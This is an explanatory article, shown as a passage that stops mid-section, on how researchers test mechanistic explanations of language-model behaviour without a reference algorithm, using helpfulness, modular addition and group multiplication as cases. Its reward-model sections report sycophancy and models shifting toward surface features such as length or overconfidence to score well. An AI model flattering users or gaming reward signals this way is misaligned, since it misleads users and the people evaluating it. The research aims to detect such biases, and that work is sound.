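# Verifying a mechanistic explanation of helpfulness and other behaviour with no known reference algorithm

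## Why is there no reference algorithm for helpfulness?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. Developers choose an architecture and a training process, and training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well. The network's procedure is whatever the finished weights compute, and nobody writes it. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part computes.

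For a few small tasks, researchers can compare a mechanistic explanation with a reference algorithm, which is a known procedure that solves the task correctly. The usual example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to be helpful, but there is no known procedure for writing the most helpful reply to a message, and people don't even agree on how to recognise such a reply. Anyone who claims to have found the mechanism of helpfulness inside a language model therefore has to check the claim in some other way.

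### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a modern model each list has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how researchers work with activations.

Suppose a model gives some answers plainly ("The answer is 12") and hedges others ("I'm not sure, but maybe 12"). A researcher records activations for both kinds. The hedged answers average (4, 3) and the plain ones average (1, −1). Subtracting the plain average from the hedged one gives (3, 4), and dividing that vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). This vector is a direction in activation space, and the researcher proposes that its presence in an activation represents hedging. To measure how much hedging a new activation contains, the researcher multiplies it by the direction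 entry by entry and adds the results. For (2, 1) that gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used this difference-of-means method on full-sized models, with hedged and plain answers much like these.

So far the researcher has only a correlation, and the model might compute the direction without using it. To find out, the researcher makes an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run, and observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains no hedging by the measure above. Steering adds more of the direction instead. Five units added to (2, 1) give (5, 5), and if the proposal is right, an answer that would have been plain is now hedged. For an activation *h* and direction *p*, ablation computes *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*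 and steering computes *h* + *cp*, where *c* is a chosen strength.

A third kind of change, the interchange intervention, swaps activations between two inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a model completing "the capital of France is" while a researcher patches in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the output changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activations carried whatever differs between the two prompts. The swap gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

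### What a mechanistic explanation asserts

A direction that passes these checks is one part of an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for the whole explanation. It must concern the network itself, not the surrounding software that samples text or calls tools. The parts it refers to must exist in the network rather than being convenient fictions. It must give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. And it must be falsifiable.

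They also separate two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, suppose one pupil knows 7 × 12 by heart and another adds 70 and 14. Both write 84, so a teacher who sees only the answers could attribute either method to the wrong pupil.

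Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for three kinds of evidence before anyone says that a single direction represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the relevant task. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher plants the hedging signal in the activations for a plain answer, the model should continue as though the answer were hedged. Many published directions meet only the first condition.

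An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes, and the network computes something definite whether or not anyone can say what it should compute. So it makes sense to look for a faithful explanation of helpful behaviour. But without a reference algorithm, researchers lack a source of good guesses about what the network might be doing and an independent standard for checking those guesses.

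### Specification, algorithm and mechanism

Discussions of this subject often confuse a specification, an algorithm and a mechanism. A specification is a rule that says which outputs are correct for every input. An algorithm is a procedure for producing those outputs. The mechanism is what one particular network does to produce its outputs, and knowing the specification or an algorithm does not reveal it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, between the goal of a computation, the procedure that carries it out and the physical machinery underneath. Researchers know a neural network's machinery completely, since it is matrix multiplication with weights they can read, but they don't know the procedure.

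| Task | Specification | Known algorithm | Mechanism in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *n* | Add, then subtract *n* when the sum reaches it | Recovered in a small transformer |
| Protein structure from sequence | The shape that the protein really takes | None that a person could carry out | Largely unknown |
| Helpful replies | None that people agree on | None | The matter in dispute |

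Clock arithmetic was the easy case, but as Sharkey and colleagues note, researchers understood only in retrospect that the small transformer did it with a Fourier transform. A task can also have a specification without any human procedure for meeting it. In protein structure prediction, for example, a laboratory can measure the real shape and check the prediction against it.

Helpfulness has no reference algorithm because the right reply depends on context and on disputed values. A good answer to "how do I treat a burn?" depends on whether the person asking is a nurse, a frightened parent or a novelist, and the message may not make that clear. It also depends on how far to respect a choice that looks foolish, which people disagree about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where objective success criteria often allow intelligence to replace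 detailed rules. According to OpenAI, the meaning of "helpful and safe" is "extremely context-dependent" and rests on value judgments that intelligence alone cannot supply.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is about the nearest thing to a specification that a developer has published. It contains firm prohibitions, defaults that users can override, and a ranking of whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Some of it is concrete. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a preamble on the ethics of tobacco. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, although a default rule against abuse would otherwise forbid the same words. The roast illustrates the difficulty, because the same reply is right for one person and wrong for another.

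For the grey areas, OpenAI lists considerations to weigh, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It also calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", so the Spec describes intended behaviour and leaves open how any model produces it. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong in situations that differ from training. Even if a model complied with the Spec on every test case, the mechanism would still be unknown.

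OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 and removed most of the older style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values, and the company wants models to exercise judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that these values are frequently in conflict and quotes a passage in which OpenAI addresses one such conflict. A model fails its users if it follows instructions only literally or aims at immediate approval, but it undermines their agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI advises avoiding both, for instance by helping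 a user reflect before sending an angry email while leaving the decision with them.

That guidance is sensible, and a thoughtful person could apply it, but it is not an algorithm for computing a reply. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new version's worked examples have overdetermined answers, so readers learn little from them about the difficult cases that a real specification would have to settle. The revision is also awkward because it changed the published standard for a network's replies between September and November, while a network whose weights stayed the same over that period would still compute the same thing.

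### What researchers measure instead

Researchers use a behavioural measure in place of a specification, which means a score that stands in for helpfulness. The score is usually based on human preferences, collected by having a rater read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A reward model is a network trained on many of these choices so that it can score a reply by itself. Developers then train a chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge model is an ordinary language model prompted to compare or grade replies. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a judge model uses to mark replies.

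People's votes on which reply is better can change when they are asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, but the researchers thought the problem serious enough to test models only on pairs where a participant had called one reply "much better".

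People also disagree with one another. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each gave every item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two of the three agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. Random guessing would produce full agreement on only 6.25%, so the labels contain a real signal, and *SocialArena* describes them as highly consistent. But the annotators disagreed on about six items in ten, which matters more to someone who needs a correct answer to check an explanation against.

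Removing a few careless raters would not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the spread of each annotator's ratings within a theme to a random baseline for that annotator. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

Reward models inherit the noise and add an ambiguity of their own. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

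P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many reward functions fit the same votes, and that collecting more votes does not settle which one is right. Some of these functions differ only by a constant, which is harmless. But if the replies that raters like also tend to be long, the votes may not distinguish a reward for quality from one that is partly for length.

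Fein and colleagues looked for such confusions in five reward models. They took school maths problems and prepared three answers to each: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one, at about 477. A reward model that tracked only correctness would pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often at either length, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalised it so heavily that they ranked short wrong answers above long right ones. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. The researchers also found sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

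Judge models have similar leanings. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, when human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer reply 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, favoured longer replies by 11.3 points more than people did, though two other small models favoured them slightly less than people did. When the two replies were swapped, the judges gave the same verdict on overall quality in only 70.3% of comparisons, and when the order changed their verdict, they mostly favoured the first reply. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read the replies they compare, found no preference for either position among its human raters.

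Rubrics do not remove the length effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on one set of medical questions, doubling the length of a reply was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the reply and the reply's position. In multi-turn conversations, the improvement in rank reached three places. Some of this may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete, but nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

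Correcting each bias as it turns up can move the bias instead of removing it. Lamparth and colleagues tried correcting for length by training a small open model against a reward model while subtracting a penalty for every token, at three strengths including zero. With no penalty, the model's stated confidence and accuracy did not change. With the penalty, replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and did worse on open trivia questions, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. The pressure to score well had moved from one surface feature to another. The team then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias instead of relocating it. They also prove that researchers cannot distinguish these two outcomes using any score on a fixed benchmark of replies, so researchers have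 to examine the replies that the retrained model produces.

### When an explanation fits the score and misses the help

All these figures compare one stand-in with another. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by measuring preference and help separately. They gave 126 people 300 maths and trivia questions, along with step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, a participant saw two plans and picked the one that looked more useful, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to solve the problem with it. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

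The team scored each plan on a combination of accuracy and speed, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is and how skilled the person answering it is at the same time. A plan therefore did not score higher just because skilled participants happened to get it.

The plan that people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time in maths and 55.7% in trivia, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did a little better, at 58.7% and 56.3%, and six reward models ranged from 50.7% to 60.0%. Differences in personal taste don't explain the human result, because participants did about equally well whether they were given the plan they had picked or the one they had rejected. The tasks are narrow and the models are now old, but the figures for human choice do not depend on how good the judges were.

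The votes did follow surface appearance. Participants liked short plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Five such features accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences, 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, and almost none of the variation in what helped. Two plans for a question about the director Andrew Stanton, for example, differed mainly in wording. People preferred the one with the phrase "biggest box office hit", and several of those given it typed the phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page.

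Suppose an interpretability team working with votes like these finds a direction in a chatbot that predicts which plans people will choose, including unseen plans. Steering along the direction raises the share of votes, and ablating it lowers the share. These findings could all be true even if the direction represents how short a plan is and how closely it echoes the question. The team would have correctly explained what wins votes but learned almost nothing about what helps people solve problems, and more experiments using the same score would keep confirming the result.

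Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the same problem using a hypothetical translation model. In the model's training text, every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that is active for these people might represent "doctor" or "male", and finding out which requires a sentence about someone who is only one of the two. For helpfulness, the corresponding cases are replies that people like but that don't help them, and replies that help people who don't like them. Balepur and colleagues collected 129 such cases, questions on which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. A direction that really tracked helpfulness would favour the more helpful plan on those questions, so they are a much better test than another thousand ordinary votes.

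### Narrowing the claim

The phrase "the mechanism of helpfulness" may also not refer to any one thing. For example, a user might paste in a cover letter and write, "Nearly done, just check the grammar." To reply well, the model has to infer what the person wants (perhaps only grammar, perhaps reassurance), follow the instruction, and decide how much to explain and whether to go along with "nearly done" when the second paragraph is a mess. A rater gives a single vote to the combined result of these processes. The last process can even work against the others, since agreeing with the user often earns a good score and sometimes does harm.

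Each vote can reflect several qualities. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the reasons annotators could choose included that a reply was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. OpenAI reports that instruction-following, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. There is also some evidence from inside reward models. When Fein and colleagues ablated a single direction for length in their models, the length bias shrank and accuracy held up. The same method had limited success against sycophancy, which the network seems to encode in a more tangled way. If a network encodes two parts of a helpfulness score this differently, a single direction is unlikely to account for the whole score.

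Lee and colleagues list what goes wrong when researchers intervene on a feature without first isolating a behaviour. The intervention changes several behaviours at once, it works on one input but fails on a similar one, and a different feature has the same effect. They say a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. The claim "this direction makes the model helpful" meets none of these requirements. A better claim would be that when a user has stated a preference earlier in the conversation, this direction represents whether the preference applies to the present request, and ablating it makes the model ignore preferences that do apply.

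A claim of that size also has something close to a right answer. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers, two annotators judged whether a stated preference applied in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25%, compared with the 68.0% at which people agreed with their own earlier votes on whole replies. The paper cautions that high agreement can be uninformative. When asked whether each preference was still valid, both annotators answered yes all 400 times, so their perfect agreement doesn't show how they would judge a preference that had lapsed. Their agreement on applicability is more informative because they used both labels.

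A well-tested but narrow account of how a model applies stated preferences does not explain helpfulness as a whole, and several accounts of this kind might still miss how the model trades one consideration against another. Some published claims are broader, such as the claim that a direction called the Assistant Axis is associated with a model's general assistant-like character. Broad claims like this need tests of the parts as well as the whole.

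### Ways to test an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues complain that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field, and they list six ways to validate a hypothesis. Researchers can use an explanation to predict activations on new inputs, or the effects of ablating or activating a component. They can use it to predict or explain unusual failures, for example by designing an input that should make the network fail. They can build a replacement part by hand from the explanation and check that the network still works, as one team did with the curve detectors of an image model. They can test their method on a network whose workings they know because someone wrote its weights by hand. They can use the explanation for a practical task, such as editing a model's behaviour or debugging a classifier. Finally, they can compare its performance on that task with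 rival methods that need no explanation. This last test is the hardest, and researchers seldom attempt it on tasks they have not picked to suit the method. Only the test on known workings requires the right explanation in advance, and for helpfulness researchers can come near it only by planting a behaviour in a model. They can still use the other five, but any test that relies on a helpfulness score inherits that score's biases.

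## What does a known algorithm settle?

Suppose a network adds three numbers and always gets the right total. It might add the first two and then the third, start with the last two, or reach the total without any partial sum. The known algorithm (*a* + *b*) + *c* gives researchers a hypothesis to test, a value to look for inside the network (*a* + *b*), and an exact prediction of the output if they change that value. It doesn't show whether the network uses that algorithm.

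### An interchange intervention on a small sum

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* works through the case of adding three numbers. On the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm computes 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. On (4, 5, 6), it computes 9 and then 15. If a researcher reruns the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but replaces the 4 with the 9 from the first step of (4, 5, 6), it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. A network is unlikely to produce 14 by accident, because it isn't the correct total for either input.

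The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They choose some neurons that might hold *a* + *b*, record their activations on the source input (4, 5, 6), and paste them into the run on the base input (1, 3, 5). If the network outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. Other outputs are informative too, because each quantity those neurons might hold would produce a particular total.

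| What the swapped neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |
| *a* | 12 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* | 14 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 16 |

With the first source, an output of 12 could mean that the neurons hold *a* or that they hold *b* + *c*, but the second source distinguishes the two. Even if every test gives the predicted output, the neurons could hold *a* and *b* separately, with the addition happening later, because this would give the same outputs as holding the sum. To tell these apart, the researcher could check whether (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6) produce the same activations in those neurons, since *a* + *b* is 9 in both.

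### Causal abstraction and its score

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this procedure into a definition. The high-level causal model is the hypothesised algorithm, written as a set of variables (here the inputs, the partial sum and the output) with a rule for computing each one. An alignment assigns each variable its own set of neurons, with a map from their activations to the variable's values, and ignores any neurons left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every aligned intervention *i*,

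τ(N after *i*) = H after ω(*i*)

Here N is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening in the network and then translating the result must always give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Few networks agree with an algorithm every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of *n* swaps on which the two outputs match:

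IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[output of N after *i* = output of H after ω(*i*)]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that takes two truth values and gets all four possible inputs right. The hypothesised algorithm has two intermediate variables, and a researcher can test each on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, although ordinary accuracy is 100%. This slightly overstates the agreement, because eight of the 32 swaps paste an input's activations into a run on the same input, so they change nothing and cannot fail. Without those eight, the IIA is 75%.

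A researcher who knows the algorithm must still work out where in the network to look for it. Stanford AI Lab calls the set of possible alignments between an algorithm and a large model astronomically large. Researchers often search for an alignment by computer, which creates other problems.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the best-studied test of whether networks use the algorithms that people expect. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned to turn the numbers into angles and add those, rather than add the numbers and subtract 113 when the total reaches 113 or more. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 8 and 6 become 240° and 180°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus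 60°, so the answer is 2.

The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of an angle. It then combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Finally it gives every candidate answer *c* a logit, the number that decides which answer wins, based on

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* sets the size of one step around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With 113 numbers on a circle, however, the nearest wrong answer gets about 0.998, so the network uses five circles with different step sizes. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, and when the network adds up the five cosines, the right answer stands out.

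Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of those five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. They also tested the account with ablations, and found that removing any one of the five frequencies significantly raised the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are), while removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions through which the neurons pass these sines and cosines to the output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

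This is strong evidence about that network, but it doesn't show that networks in general add this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in architecture produces a different algorithm. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. Model B was standard, while in Model A they fixed the attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others, at a constant value. Both models solved the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. Model B added angles as Nanda's network had, a method they named the Clock, while Model A used a different method they named the Pizza.

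The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre, and doubling it also gives 60°. So the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

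That weakness shows up in the formula for the logits:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and compared both formulas with Model A's logits. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%. A team that knew only the Clock would have found circles in the embeddings and a fairly good fit, and might well have stopped there. The Pizza formula also predicts that Model A, when restricted to a single circle, will fail at particular values of *a* − *b*. When the researchers tested this, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at those values. Model B's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

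Zhong and colleagues could also explain roughly why a network ends up with one method or the other. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. As they increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. By the team's strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The team left the non-circular algorithms for later study.

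### What later work on arithmetic has settled

In the Pizza account, Zhong and colleagues established that a block of neurons doubles the angle. They did this by listing the block's outputs for every possible input, but did not explain how the neurons do the doubling. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses this and describes the neurons as carrying out a numerical integration.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one of Zhong's Pizza networks, a group of neurons with the same frequency responds to roughly every fourth number. Each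 group narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates, and together the groups leave only one. The match with the theorem is approximate because the modulus, 59, is prime, so no even spacing fits it exactly.

The earlier distinction is still valid because the two networks can share an abstract procedure but differ in which sums they get wrong when damaged. Predicting those errors requires the finer description. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition identities outside transformers, in an image generator.

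Modular multiplication took longer to explain because researchers used the wrong coordinates. Networks learned the task, but their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, which earlier studies took as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the weights looked this way because they were analysed with the Fourier transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network can be seen to convert multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which is 1. Mathematical knowledge of the task gave researchers both a candidate algorithm and a way to rewrite the weights that made the pattern visible.

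Knowing the correct algorithm can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks whose input weights form near-square waves. The researchers extracted the timing of those waves and used it to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The paper concludes that the correct algorithm was already present in rough form and that further training sharpens it. That may be so, but networks this accurate poorly describe how the originals get nearly every sum wrong. The same caution applies, much more mildly, when an ablation improves performance, as it did for Nanda and colleagues, because the ablated network is closer to the algorithm than the original was.

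### The dispute over group multiplication

A harder case involves the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Doing one and then another always gives one of the 120, an operation called group multiplication. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to compute the result. They proposed that a network looks up a matrix for each of the two rearrangements, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with each candidate answer. In their account, the comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest for the right candidate.

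Their evidence resembled the evidence for the Clock. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The team could recover the product matrices from the neurons' activations almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations that represented the larger family's product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, and replacing the neurons with the predicted matrix entries cut the loss by 70%.

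Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps check whether a particular object ends up in a particular place. The first rearrangement moves the object to one position, and the second moves whatever is in a possibly different position to the target place. The neuron assigns a number to each of these two positions, and the numbers cancel, as 4 and −4 do, exactly when the positions are the same. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, identify the answer without multiplying any matrices. The title refers to cosets because the set of rearrangements that put a given object in a given place is an example of one.

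Both algorithms are correct, and much of the evidence fits either one. Stander and colleagues proved that a network counting shared cosets would also produce logits that correlate with the traces. But they could not reproduce all the earlier evidence, and they found signs of matrix multiplication only in the trivial case of tracking whether a rearrangement is odd or even. So the two teams disagree about some of the facts as well as how to interpret them.

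To test their coset account, Stander and colleagues intervened on 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both inputs' contributions and fell to zero when they reversed only one. They had predicted both results, because their account depends on the two contributions to each neuron cancelling. However, matrix multiplication predicts the same results, because (−A)(−B) = AB and (−A)B = −AB. Another intervention separates the accounts better. The neurons normally output zero when the contributions sum to a negative number, so each neuron misses some cases in which they don't cancel. Replacing that rule with the absolute value should therefore help a coset network. When they did this, accuracy was 100% and the loss fell. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. Nearly all the neurons also took constant values on cosets, which the matrix account doesn't predict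 either.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, set out to reconcile the two accounts with a third description, the ρ-set circuit. They also wrote compact proofs, which use an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network with less work than checking every input. This test requires a definition of accuracy, and it is demanding because an explanation that omits something the network relies on will give a weak guarantee.

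The coset account has better evidence than the other original account, but discovering this took a second team, a rival algorithm and an unusual choice of intervention. The first team had a correct algorithm, a good fit and successful ablations, but none of these showed that the network used that algorithm rather than another correct one.

### What is lost for helpfulness

Stander and colleagues list their advantages: every possible input, a natural mathematical basis for analysing the network, a small model, and a well-studied task with one right answer. They still found the work difficult. Someone studying helpfulness has none of these and must also find substitutes for what a known algorithm would provide.

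- There are no expected intermediate values. Arithmetic suggests looking for *a* + *b*, but no theory of good advice says what a model must compute before it replies. Researchers can partly make up for this by studying a judgment that people make reliably, such as whether a user's stated preference applies to the present request. A swap then has a predicted result. If activations from a conversation where the preference applies go into one where it does not, the reply should start to follow the preference.

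- There is no definition of error. A network either outputs 14 or it doesn't, while one reply can be slightly better than another in the opinion of some readers. But IIA compares the network with the hypothesis, not with the truth, so researchers need only a predicted reply and not a correct one. They can predict something easy to check, such as whether a suggested recipe contains meat after a swap that should make the model treat the user as vegetarian. Whether that feature helps anyone needs separate evidence, such as the problem-solving trials that Balepur and colleagues ran.

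- There is no source of complete hypotheses. Mathematics supplied the Clock, the matrices and the cosets, each specific enough to predict an output for every input. Research on helpfulness tends to produce fragments, such as a direction that is stronger in replies that people like, and these predict only that a score will go up or down. Researchers can write out several rival accounts in enough detail to disagree, then choose swaps that separate them, as the source (2, 5, 9) did for the small sum. They can also plant a behaviour in a model and check whether their methods recover it.

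## Can several explanations pass the same tests?

A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the evidence. Two numbers that add up to 10 could be 6 and 4 or 7 and 3, but if they also differ by 2, they must be 6 and 4. Similarly, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if no rival passes every test that it passes.

The same evidence often fits several explanations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call such a group an equivalence class, meaning hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available interactions. They compare it to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new experiment may distinguish two explanations that earlier tests could not.

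When several explanations pass the same tests, choosing between them is harder for helpfulness than for modular addition, because helpfulness has no known algorithm to narrow the candidates. A team that finds one explanation that passes its tests doesn't know how many others would also have passed.

### Two circuits in one small network

Exclusive or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute it with four hidden neurons, here called A to D, where any output above 0.5 means true.

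| Inputs | A | B | C | D | Output: A − 2B + C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B alone give the right answer on all four inputs, using the rule "at least one, but not both". So do C and D alone, using the rule "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each pair looks like a complete explanation, but the network uses both pairs. Ablating either pair changes no answers, so a researcher who ablates one pair at a time would conclude that neither matters.

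The neurons are ambiguous too. A takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" would call it an "or" gate, while a cut-off of 1.5 would make it an "and" gate. The "and" reading fails here because the later steps could not get the right answer from A and B. But a researcher could also count low values as "on" and call A a "neither" gate, and changing the next gate to match would keep every answer right.

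Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks that had learned Boolean functions. The networks were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation made of logic gates and check each one against the field's usual criteria. They tried two strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. The first was to find a part of the network, or circuit, that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways. The second was to write down an algorithm and then search for the activations that carry it out. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with several parts of it. These conditions are about as easy as they could be, so there is little reason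 to expect a unique explanation of a chatbot's behaviour by default.

Better-chosen interventions can rule out some explanations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of posts on the same problem in toy networks, reports that intervening inside the network helped to show which circuit was the better explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an example from neuroscience. When a mouse is about to move, a motor area on each side of its brain shows preparatory activity. Each side might sustain this activity by itself, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon after they stopped. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can keep the preparation going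 and restore the other. Removing both pairs of neurons at once is the equivalent step in the small network, which then answers "false" to every input.

### Distributed alignment search

Starting with the algorithm is difficult in practice because a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search to deal with this.

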